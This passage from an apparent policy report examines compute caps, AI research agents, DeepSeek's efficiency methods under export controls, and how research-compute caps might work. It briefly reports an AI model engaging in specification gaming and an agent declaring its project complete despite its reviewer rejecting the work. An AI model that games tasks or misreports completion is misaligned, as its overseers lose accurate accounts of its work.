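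The 15% threshold is just as uncertain. If algorithmic efficiency has been growing tenfold a year, as Anson Ho of Epoch AI guesses, the return to research is about 2.1 instead of 1, and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. The figure of 6.5 comes from the effect of extra training compute, and better algorithms may not raise capability in the same way if their benefits depend on scale. Cunningham and colleagues call the calibration very rough.

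Acceleration would be much less likely under Whitfill and Wu's second version. If labour and experiments are complements, a fixed supply of experiments eventually limits research effort, however capable the AI researchers become. Progress could then accelerate indefinitely only if new ideas became easier to find as methods improved. But a constant number of human researchers would then have been enough to cause the acceleration, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

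Tadepalli splits the condition in two. The share of research tasks that AI can do must grow fast enough that the tasks left to people don't hold up the rest. AI must also produce more research per unit of compute, because otherwise automating more tasks just leaves less compute for each one. Progress accelerates only if both returns are above 1. Tadepalli estimates the first at 3.45 (95% range 0.60 to 8.22) and the second at 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52).

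Both conditions held in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, since the data are noisy and describe past development. Nearly half of the uncertainty comes from one input, the rate at which AI becomes more efficient. The calculation also includes the compute that runs AI researchers but not any shortage of compute for their experiments. A cap that limited experiments might therefore prevent the acceleration in some of the simulations where it occurred.

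### Choosing better experiments

AI could ease a shortage of experiment compute by choosing experiments better. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this in *TasteVal* on eight tasks, including selecting pretraining data and fine-tuning models. The model being tested chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments on a single H100 chip for up to 40 hours. For comparison, 24 human experts attempted the tasks with the same coding agent, and the best human attempt at each task served as the standard.

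The best of 20 AI models, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). GPT-4, from 2023, was 0.03 times as efficient as the experts. Since December 2025, this ratio has doubled about every three months for leading models.

This matters even if σ is only 0.5. In the production function, ten times the labour alone then raises research effort to 1.8. If the new researchers also got 2.3 times as much out of each unit of compute, effort would rise to about 3.7, well above the table's ceiling of 2, which applies to labour that adds ideas without improving the experiments.

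Longer thinking can also replace some experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep working between experiments instead of sitting idle, its compute efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38 and the total cost of a run rose by 53%. The confidence interval for the efficiency gain was 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. In the runs with extra thinking, the model often predicted its results and listed the conditions under which it would stop an experiment.

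A frontier laboratory might benefit less than these results suggest. The tasks provide a quick, clear score, but researchers often have to devise their own measure of progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts, who had seen their scores. With so few tasks, the drop was not statistically significant. The efficiency figures also compare how long researchers take on one chip. A model that finishes in half the time would not necessarily do as well with half the chips in a large cluster, where many experiments run at once.

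The models' final results have improved much more slowly than their efficiency. Their gain over a simple baseline has doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Recent models reach the experts' results quickly, but they don't lead by as much in final results as in compute efficiency. Claude Fable 5.1 also rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it could mistake a lucky run for an improvement. The strongest human researchers measured this random variation first and ignored gains smaller than it.

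Jaffe and Sherburn also added better experiments to the condition for acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues had calculated without them. They assumed that the recent trend continues and applies equally in frontier research, so that each ECI point makes experiment compute about 15% more productive. If AI did all the research, the condition would hold over most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the value of more capable AI researchers. If a third of research spending still went to people, it would hold only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. These results are extrapolated from tasks on one chip, but they suggest that some human involvement could prevent the acceleration.

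### Do agents keep improving with larger budgets?

METR compares agents with people by what they achieve for the same money. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which the agent and people achieve equal results. On smaller budgets the agent achieves more than people, and on larger ones it achieves less. In July 2026, METR estimated this horizon for six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, starting from a record set in March. People needed roughly $2,500 of labour to make training 1% faster.

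Each agent could use 32 H100s and spend up to $10,000 on experiments and its own running costs. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The other four had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a speedup of about 1.5%. The newer models kept finding small improvements, but each doubling of the budget added only about as much as the previous one. People did better than the agents at larger budgets because their cost per 1% speedup had stayed roughly constant.

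These horizons depend heavily on the cost of human work, for which METR has only a rough estimate. Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120 if a 1% gain cost people only $1,000, and $14,400 if it cost them $10,000. METR thinks its set-up wasted money, since experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, but it doubts a cheaper set-up would have produced much larger speedups.

The human contributors used far less compute. The two people METR interviewed each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their records combined, and one said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Skilled labour can evidently replace a lot of compute in a contest where a training run takes less than two minutes. This substitution would be harder in frontier pretraining, where each test is far more expensive.

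Newer models might do better. The July test left out Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* found that Fable 5 could beat the record in a similar contest, to train an image classifier as quickly as possible on one chip. But people had put less effort into that contest, and the model also stood out for specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of a task while defeating its purpose.

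*Infrathon* (November 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on software that trains and runs AI models. It compared one long attempt at a task with several short ones using the same total chip time. The long attempt won 9 of 12 comparisons, including all four on complete systems. For small components, taking the best of four short attempts worked about as well. These models can therefore build on their earlier work over a long run, at least on large tasks. But *Infrathon* did not compare them with people in these tests, so we don't know whether the models' expenditure horizons would be much longer.

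### Few new ideas so far

Agents have a much weaker record at inventing methods. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human-developed one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas in their tests. An AI model reviewed 540 of the solutions submitted by AI agents and found no invented components, nor did it find any in about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. Most of the stronger solutions combined published methods. But the human experts didn't invent anything in these tests either, so the result may reflect the limits of working for 40 hours on one chip more than a difference between people and AI.

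Agents also sometimes fail to use the resources they have. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents worked on two research projects with compute, token and time budgets. Both finished with more than half of their token budget unspent. One agent tried six approaches and ruled them all out within 14 hours, but never changed its approach in the remaining 110 hours. The other declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own AI reviewer had rejected the paper again. Extra compute would have made no difference in these cases.

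AI companies nevertheless report that AI does a large and growing share of their research. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The company has also sorted its research into 378 kinds of task, weighted by the staff time each takes. Tadepalli notes that Anthropic published only the totals, so outsiders can't check which tasks AI has taken over.

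OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from fairly vague instructions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. OpenAI says its researchers use GPT-5.6 Sol at every stage of development, from fixing training systems to running experiments.

These reports are compatible with the weaker test results, because a company can give AI a lot of routine work without getting any inventions from it. The reports also don't show how much faster research has become, since a company could automate a quarter of its work and still wait just as long for its experiments to finish.

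### A cap in 2023 and a cap now

If a per-run cap had taken effect in 2023, developers could have added research labour only by hiring. AI did so little research at the time that Whitfill and Wu left its contribution out of their data. Staff numbers at OpenAI and Anthropic were growing two- to threefold a year, but the supply of people who can do this work is limited. Progress under the cap would have depended on these researchers and on how much compute they had for experiments.

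Under a per-run cap imposed now, a developer would keep its existing models and could run AI researchers on the chips it was not allowed to combine into a larger training run. Better algorithms would make the permitted models more capable and cheaper to run, adding to the supply of research labour. The historical rates of progress come mostly from years without this extra labour, so they may understate how fast algorithms would improve under a cap today.

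How much AI agents would speed up algorithmic progress depends on how well their labour can replace experiments. In the example at the start of this section, a hundredfold increase in labour raises research effort 30-fold if labour substitutes easily for experiments, but less than twofold if it substitutes poorly, not counting any gain from better-chosen experiments. The test results suggest that agents would first speed up work on tuning and combining known methods. Progress that needed another invention like the transformer might still depend mainly on people.

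By contrast, a cap on all research compute could restrict more today than in 2023. In 2023, it would have limited experiments but not the labour of the people designing them. Today, if it also counted the compute that runs AI agents, it would limit both, and a developer would have to choose between running more agents and running more experiments.

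## Did export controls make Chinese AI laboratories more efficient?

The US policy of restricting which AI chips Chinese companies can buy is the closest thing to a real trial of a compute cap. In December 2024, more than two years after the first restrictions, DeepSeek released V3, a model close to the best American ones on many tests, and put its training cost at under $6 million. Many commentators concluded that a shortage of chips had forced Chinese engineers to find better methods. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) states that "scarcity fosters innovation." On this view, American companies with plenty of compute feel less pressure to use it well, so the controls may have sped up Chinese progress instead of slowing it. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) likewise argues that Chinese laboratories are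 working around hardware limits.

If export controls did make Chinese laboratories more efficient, a cap on training compute might do the same for all laboratories. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* cites DeepSeek-V3 as a sign that models would keep improving if compute stopped growing. V3 would then also be a real case of the redirected research that economists predict. But its efficiency may have had little to do with the controls.

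### Which chips could Chinese developers buy?

The first controls on AI chips, in October 2022, barred Nvidia's A100 and H100, which were then the leading chips for training. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. As Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, explain, the H800 differs from the H100 mainly in how fast it exchanges data with neighbouring chips, at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. (It is also slower at very high-precision arithmetic, which AI training hardly uses.)

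The US government also barred the H800 in October 2023. That left the H20, which Amodei describes in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* as less efficient for training but better for running models. In December 2024 the government closed further loopholes and tightened its limits on chipmaking equipment, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). A month later, according to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), it issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers of chip access.

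The Trump administration withdrew the three-tier rule in 2025 but began to require licences for the H20. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that the licence requirement left Nvidia with a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold stock. By early 2026 the government was letting Nvidia export the more powerful H200 to China. Even so, Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* describes Chinese laboratories as critically short of compute.

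### How DeepSeek got more out of its chips

V3 combines several methods, each of which eases a different shortage. Its sparse mixture-of-experts layers reduce the amount of arithmetic. Most layers contain 256 small networks called experts, plus one more that processes every token. For each token, a router scores the 256 experts and selects the eight with the highest scores, so only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters are used. Zhao and colleagues calculate that training V3 takes about 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with 394 billion for a 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba and 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, both of which use all their parameters for every token.

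A router can overload a few experts while the chips that hold the others sit idle. Earlier designs discouraged this by adding a penalty to the training loss, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 (2024) describes a less damaging method. The software adds a small bonus to each expert's score when the router chooses which experts to use. After every training step, it lowers the bonus of overloaded experts and raises the bonus of underused ones.

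DeepSeek's V3 compresses its attention memory to save space. While a transformer generates text, it stores numbers called keys and values for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to recompute them. These take up a lot of memory, and the chip has to read through them for each new token. In V2, released earlier in 2024, DeepSeek trained the model to compress them into one short list per token in each layer and to reconstruct what it needs from that list. V3 uses the same technique and stores about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. For a text of 100,000 tokens, that is 7 gigabytes instead of 52.

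Most of this benefit comes when people use the model, but it also helps with reinforcement learning, in which a model has to generate huge numbers of attempts. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, added this kind of training to V3. A common approach trains a second large model to predict how well an answer will score. DeepSeek saved resources by doing without this second model. Its method, called GRPO, generates several answers to the same question and compares each with the group's average.

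DeepSeek did most of V3's training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed and halves the memory. But an 8-bit format can represent only a narrow range of values, so a single extreme number can force a coarse scale on all the numbers that share it, increasing their rounding error. DeepSeek therefore gave a separate scale to every group of 128 numbers passing between layers. The H800 also keeps only about 14 bits when it adds up 8-bit products, so DeepSeek's code moved the running totals to more precise hardware after every 128 terms. In tests on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit numbers.

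The communication code reduces delays from the H800's slower links. The experts sit on many chips, so each token's data has to travel to the experts that the router picks and back. Sparse experts make the delays worse because they save arithmetic but add traffic. DeepSeek found that its chips would spend about as long on this traffic as on arithmetic. Its DualPipe algorithm splits the work into pieces and sends the data for one piece while the chips compute another, so the traffic causes almost no delay. DeepSeek also restricted each token to experts on at most four servers. Each server receives the data once over the slow network and passes it on through its faster internal links.

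| Method | What it saves | Shortage it eased | Value under a limit counted in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse expert layers | Operations per token | Chips in general | High |
| Compressed attention memory | Memory, and time spent reading it | Chips for running models | Low |
| 8-bit training | Time and memory per operation | Chips in general | None |
| DualPipe and communication code | Time spent waiting for data | The H800's slower links | None |

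Export controls limit chips, so getting more work out of each chip is valuable. But a lot of the engineering that made DeepSeek-V3 famous saves time rather than operations, so it would not help under a limit counted in FLOP. Much of the fall in GPT-2's training time likewise came from running operations faster rather than from needing fewer of them.

DeepSeek's V4 models, released in April 2026, continue along the same lines. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* explains that some layers merge the stored keys and values of every four tokens into one entry and use only the most relevant entries, while other layers compress further. For a million-token text, the larger model, V4-Pro, needs 27% of the operations per token and 10% of the memory for stored keys and values that its predecessor V3.2 needed, according to DeepSeek (2026). V4 also uses Muon, the optimizer from the NanoGPT speedrun.

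Comparing the smaller model, V4-Flash, with V3 gives a rough idea of how much pretraining improved. V4-Flash uses 13 billion parameters per token and trained on 32 trillion tokens, so by the usual approximation its pretraining took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ for V3. Before post-training, V4-Flash outperforms V3.2, an updated version of V3, on most of DeepSeek's internal benchmarks. In 16 months, DeepSeek got a better model with about a quarter less pretraining compute.

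### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek calculated the cost of training V3 by multiplying 2.788 million hours of H800 time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million. Pretraining took about 96% of the hours. Nearly all the rest went to teaching the model to handle longer texts, and post-training took only 5,000 hours. A cluster of 2,048 chips could do all of this in about 57 days.

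The number of chip-hours DeepSeek reported for V3 is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to a model of V3's design and predicts about 2.5 million chip-hours, slightly fewer than DeepSeek reported. The known relationship between a model's size and its training compute can therefore explain the figure without assuming a secret breakthrough or a false report.

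But the figure covers only one run and, according to DeepSeek's report, excludes earlier research and ablation experiments. Gregory Allen, of the think tank CSIS, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that hundreds of experiments came before the final run. Even a single check could take a lot of compute. To test 8-bit training, DeepSeek trained a model about the size of V2 on about a trillion tokens, which works out to roughly 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. It also needed a 16-bit run for comparison, and the two runs together would have taken nearly 8% as much compute as V3's pretraining.

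The figure of 5,000 hours for post-training is also misleading on its own, because V3 learned some of its reasoning from examples that a model in the R1 series had produced, and the figure doesn't include the computing time used to develop that model. It also leaves out spending on salaries and data.

V3's $6 million covered one training run, but people compared it with American companies' whole research budgets, which run to billions. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train. A fairer comparison is with Llama 3.1 405B, which *Rethinking LLM Advancement* reports took 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s, 11 times as many as V3 took on slightly inferior chips. This comparison still favors V3, though, because Llama has no sparse experts and critics of MIRI's catch-up study singled it out as inefficient.

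### Older ideas and older habits

Many of these methods appeared before October 2022 or outside China, which suggests that scarcity did not produce them. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* traces sparse experts back to 1991, and researchers at Google had built very large language models with them by 2021. Multi-query attention, an earlier way of shrinking the store of keys and values, dates from 2019. DeepSeek's report credits several earlier studies for low-precision training, and a 2023 paper for the way DualPipe splits up part of the work.

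American companies with plenty of chips also had good reason to save compute, because a more efficient method lets them train a better model on the same hardware. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes GPT-4 as the start of the industry's shift to sparse mixture-of-experts models, although OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's design.

An and colleagues, who work at DeepSeek, also show that the company was economizing on hardware before the export controls. In 2021 the team built a cluster of 10,000 A100 chips, which were then still legal, and chose a cheaper version of the chip that came with a much simpler network. Each server had one network card, while Nvidia's standard design had nine. The cluster delivered about 83% of the standard design's performance for 60% of the price, and the team wrote its own communication software to make up for the weaker hardware. When the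 H800 arrived with slower links, these engineers had already spent years working with slow links that they had chosen in order to save money.

Some of the work on V3 was clearly a response to the controls. Zhao and colleagues write that they limited each token to four servers, and chose how to divide the model among chips, to suit the H800. They also report that their network design could have connected 16,384 chips, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over 2,000. But the adaptations to the H800 mostly recovered performance lost to its slower links. With H100s, the engineers could have skipped some of this work and spent the time on something else.

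DeepSeek introduced a compressed attention memory and a new way of balancing the experts, and V3 was the first openly available large model trained in 8-bit precision. Josephson points out that V3's most important methods work best at large scale. A developer with too few chips for large runs would have trouble discovering or checking such methods, so Josephson expects hardware controls to slow progress without stopping it.

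### Was V3 ahead of the trend?

Amodei argued in January 2025 that V3 was "on-trend at best". He guessed that the cost of reaching a given capability falls about fourfold a year. V3 came out roughly a year after American companies had developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, so a model as good as those should have cost about a quarter as much. Amodei judged V3 to be worse than them by the equivalent of a factor of two in compute, so ordinary progress would bring its cost down to about an eighth of theirs.

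By this standard V3 was unremarkable. It was about five times cheaper than Claude 3.5 Sonnet if Sonnet cost $30 million, and about nine times cheaper if Sonnet cost $50 million. However, the test can't detect a modest effect of scarcity, because nobody knows the trend precisely. V3 should have been six times cheaper if costs were falling threefold a year, and 20 times cheaper if they were falling tenfold. Amodei also has an interest in the answer, because he heads a competitor and advocates stricter controls. He also made the judgement that V3 was worse by a factor of two.

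Still, the argument rules out the claims of early 2025 that implied savings of a hundredfold or more. V3 matched the level of earlier models, and James Sanders, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, points out in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* that matching an existing level takes less and less compute over time.

### How short of chips was DeepSeek?

It isn't clear that DeepSeek was severely short of chips when it developed V3. Amodei cited reports by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the company had about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth around $1 billion. If so, the 2,048 chips in V3's training cluster were about 4% of DeepSeek's stock. Amodei guessed that the big American companies had only two to three times as many chips as DeepSeek, and concluded that the controls were "not the main factor" behind its innovations.

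DeepSeek reportedly had a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s. It could buy H800s legally until October 2023, and H20s were still legal when it trained V3. Any H100s must have been smuggled, though Nvidia said that DeepSeek's work complied fully with the controls. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* attributes part of DeepSeek's success to failures in how the US carried out the earlier controls. V3 therefore shows what good engineers could do with chips that the controls failed to keep from them, and is weaker evidence of what they could do without such chips.

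In a 2024 interview quoted in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's account of a company with plenty of hardware, though Liang may have been thinking of future models, for which the existing stock would be too small. His statement also undermines the idea that scarcity was a benefit. A company can respond cleverly to a shortage and still achieve less than it would have with more chips.

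The shortage is easier to see in later years. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. DeepSeek charged up to 12 times as much for V4 Pro as for V4 Flash at release and attributed the difference to "constraints in high-end compute capacity", according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, said that Flash was trained partly on Huawei hardware. The split between Huawei and Nvidia chips in V4's training is unknown, according to Quartz (2026).

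### Learning from American models

Chinese developers could also save compute by training on the outputs of stronger American models, a practice called distillation. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

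In talks with the US in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026), one US official said Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Technical evidence suggests that the effect could be large. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The version with 7 billion parameters scored 92.8% on competition mathematics (the MATH benchmark), close to R1's 97.3%. It fell much further behind on graduate-level science questions (GPQA), scoring 49.1% to R1's 71.5%. Epoch AI calculates that distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed severalfold for the science questions and by orders of magnitude for the mathematics.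 It thinks severalfold savings are plausible across a broad range of abilities.

Distillation doesn't require much data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1, and based on Anthropic's accusations against MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot, MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from its interactions with Claude. But small models can't absorb everything a large one knows, and strong reasoning usually also requires a model to learn from its own trial and error. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation makes a tenfold compute disadvantage several times smaller but doesn't eliminate it.

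Chinese developers also benefited from knowing what had worked. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and several other laboratories had models of the same type within months. Amodei regarded R1 as essentially a replication of o1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, but DeepSeek already knew the approach was worth trying.

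These sources of efficiency are hard to separate from methods the laboratories developed themselves. A several-fold saving from distillation would be as large as a typical year of algorithmic progress. DeepSeek's published methods show that it did important work of its own, but comparing a Chinese model's compute with an American model's can't show how much of the difference came from that work.

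### Does scarcity produce more innovation?

Jin and colleagues compared Chinese and American research on saving compute. They used keywords to find AI papers on subjects such as compressing models or running them with less memory. After October 2022, the number of these papers from China rose relative to the number from the US. The comparison is imperfect because the two countries differ in more than their access to chips.

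This is weak evidence that scarcity redirected research, although it is what we would expect if scarcity had done so. Jin and colleagues counted papers on efficiency instead of measuring their share of each country's output, and Chinese AI research as a whole was growing quickly. Their data start in 2022, so they can hardly show whether the rise began before the controls. OpenAI also released ChatGPT less than two months after the first controls, which gave researchers everywhere a new reason to make large models cheaper. Jin and colleagues claim only an association. More papers on efficiency also would not show that Chinese methods improved faster than American ones.

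Other economic research is less relevant to the question. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies that found no sign that export controls had held back innovation. The affected companies spent more on research and filed more patents. This may be evidence of how chipmakers respond, but it doesn't measure progress in training methods. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) notes that there is little empirical evidence even on the finances of the companies the US has targeted.

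Without a good statistical test, any answer has to rely more on theoretical arguments. Epoch AI plausibly argues that scarce compute might help, because a laboratory with small training runs loses less when a risky design fails and so may be more willing to try one. But a laboratory with more compute can run more experiments, and it can usually pay for more of the best researchers. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Google and OpenAI, which both have abundant compute, developed the transformer, today's large language models and the first reasoning models. Epoch AI concludes that, if anything, laboratories with less compute probably innovate more slowly.

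### How far behind are Chinese models now?

On 3 December 2026, the best Chinese model with downloadable weights, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Sebastian Raschka calculated this lag in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* from benchmark scores published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. In April, DeepSeek estimated that its V4-Pro model was three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning. The lag appears longer in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, were six to seven months behind.

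A lag in months implies a rough difference in effective compute. Suppose the frontier's effective compute grows 12-fold a year, fourfold from larger runs and threefold from better methods. A three-month lag then corresponds to a difference of about 1.9-fold, and a lag of six and a half months to about 3.8-fold. Both are well below the tenfold difference in spending that Epoch AI found between Anthropic and two of the Chinese companies. This fits Epoch AI's view that compute-poor laboratories can make up only part of their disadvantage.

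The comparison is loose, because Moonshot wasn't one of those two companies and a distilled model may do better on benchmarks than elsewhere. American developers may also keep their strongest models to themselves. A short lag doesn't mean that the controls have had no effect, since Chinese models might have been level or ahead without them. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that the gap with the US may be widening. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), however, casts doubt on whether China's hardware disadvantage will last in the longer term, because Chinese companies are improving their own chips and memory.

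### Why a global cap would be different

Chinese developers could learn from leading laboratories that were still advancing. Under a global cap, the leaders would have nobody ahead of them to learn from, so China's record is better evidence about how quickly other laboratories would catch up than about how quickly the leaders would advance.

A leading developer could still use distillation to combine specialist models. To build V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialists in mathematics, coding and other subjects, then trained a single model to imitate all of them. Under a per-run cap, a developer might train many specialists, each within the limit, and combine them in the same way. This might evade the cap, depending on whether the rules counted the compute used for the specialists.

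The controls also never held Chinese training compute constant. V4-Pro's pretraining took nearly 10²⁵ FLOP, about three times as much as V3's, so only part of the improvement between them came from better methods. V4-Flash is closer to a model trained under a cap, because it outperformed V3's successor while using less compute than V3 did. But in the 16 months between V3 and V4, DeepSeek could draw on ideas from laboratories with much larger budgets. The Muon optimizer, for instance, came from a contest in the US.

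In other ways the controls were harsher than a per-run cap would be. They made chips scarce for experiments as well as for final runs. Chinese developers also had to work on problems that a cap would not create, such as slow links between chips and, more recently, making their software work on Huawei's chips.

A global cap would also move many more people into efficiency research than export controls did. Chinese laboratories had to look for efficient methods with a small share of the world's AI compute, while the companies with the most chips and the highest salaries could keep building larger models. Under a cap, those companies would have to compete on efficiency too, and they might find better methods for a fixed amount of compute much faster than the Chinese laboratories did on their own.

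## Which limits would slow algorithmic research as well?

Large companies could turn to efficiency research only if the cap allowed it. A limit on the size of training runs barely restricts research, while a limit on research compute covers nearly everything a company does to improve its models.

| Limit | What it restricts | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Per-run cap | The size of each training run | Experiments below the cap, AI research agents, longer reasoning when people use a model |
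| Research compute cap | Training runs, experiments and research agents, which share one allowance | Human thinking, serving customers, research outside the capped companies |
| Limit on pretraining loss | Pretraining a better predictor | Experiments, research agents, post-training, longer reasoning |
| Limit on research itself | Work on better general-purpose methods | Running existing models, research on narrow or safe uses |

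### Caps on single training runs

The main compute thresholds now in law impose duties on developers, who may train models of any size if they meet them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can restrict a model's sale because of its risks, but not because of its compute. California's SB 53 requires developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to publish information about their models and report critical safety incidents. The largest must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold.

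A real cap at one of these levels would gradually lose its effect. Suppose a dangerous capability needs 10²⁷ FLOP today and the cap is 10²⁵. Developers can reach the capability legally once better methods have cut the compute it needs by a factor of 100. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, this takes ln 100 / ln r years, or about 11 years if r is 1.5, 4 years if r is 3 and 2 years if r is 10.

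The faster catch-up rates would apply if a company had trained such a model before the cap took effect. Otherwise, progress would probably be closer to the slower rates for the frontier.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) recommends that governments lower the cap when dangerous models become trainable below it. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10²³ after three years to block the same capabilities. That is about as much compute as researchers used on all the experiments for multi-token prediction, the most compute-intensive innovation in Barnett's earlier catalogue. A per-run cap that kept falling would therefore begin to restrict research too, which might slow the algorithmic progress that makes lowering the cap necessary.

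A regulator can only enforce the cap on hardware it can monitor, which limits how far the cap can fall. Barnett argues that regulating compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip could train a dangerous model. The next table shows how soon that could happen for a capability that needs 10²⁷ FLOP today. It assumes that an H100 delivers about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP in a year of training and that a gaming chip is a sixth as fast. Better chips would shorten all the times in the last two columns.

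| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Years until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough | Years until 16 H100s can do it in a year | Years until one gaming chip can do it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 11.4 | 21 | 32 |
| 3× | 4.2 | 7.8 | 12 |
| 10× | 2.0 | 3.7 | 5.7 |
| 16× | 1.7 | 3.1 | 4.7 |

These are extrapolations over very large factors, and nobody knows whether the compute needed for a capability can keep falling that far. Small models can't hold as much information as large ones, so some capabilities may have a minimum compute requirement well above what a gaming chip can deliver.

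Developers could also get around a cap by training one model across many clusters, each too small to be monitored. Barnett notes that both frontier companies and smaller groups publish research on how to do this efficiently. A regulator could limit how much memory an unmonitored cluster may have. It could also monitor smaller clusters, but it would then have to track far more owners.

How much post-training could add under a per-run cap depends on which compute the cap counts. California's threshold includes the compute for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Under a cap with the same definition, a developer would have to divide its allowance between pretraining and reinforcement learning. If the cap covered only pretraining, a developer could use unlimited compute for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning gave early reasoning models the equivalent of a tenfold increase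 in pretraining compute on some benchmarks.

Under either definition, developers could let a finished model reason for longer each time someone uses it. They would have plenty of chips for this, because the cap would stop them from using them for larger training runs. The gains would be greatest on problems whose answers a model can check, such as mathematics and programming.

### Caps on research compute

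The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has made the most detailed proposal for a research compute cap. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies publish audited figures on how they use their chips and move most of the compute out of "capabilities" research.

A company would first log who ran each job on its chips, when, on which chips and for how many hours. For research jobs, it would also log the code and data. It would then convert the hours to a common unit, such as H100-hours, and sort the jobs into categories, partly by hand and partly with AI. The capabilities category includes experiments on algorithms and data, training more capable models, and running AI agents that help with either. A job that advances both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities.

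In a longer version with the same title on the project's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest publishing the results every two weeks. Each disclosure would describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had classed as something other than capabilities research, so that outsiders could judge the classification. An independent auditor would check the figures. Dean and Larsen admit that capabilities research is hard to define precisely, but they think an imprecise definition is acceptable as long as no company can advance capabilities much with compute from the other categories.

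Larsen and Dean illustrate the effect with an imaginary company:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research, including customer data used in training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
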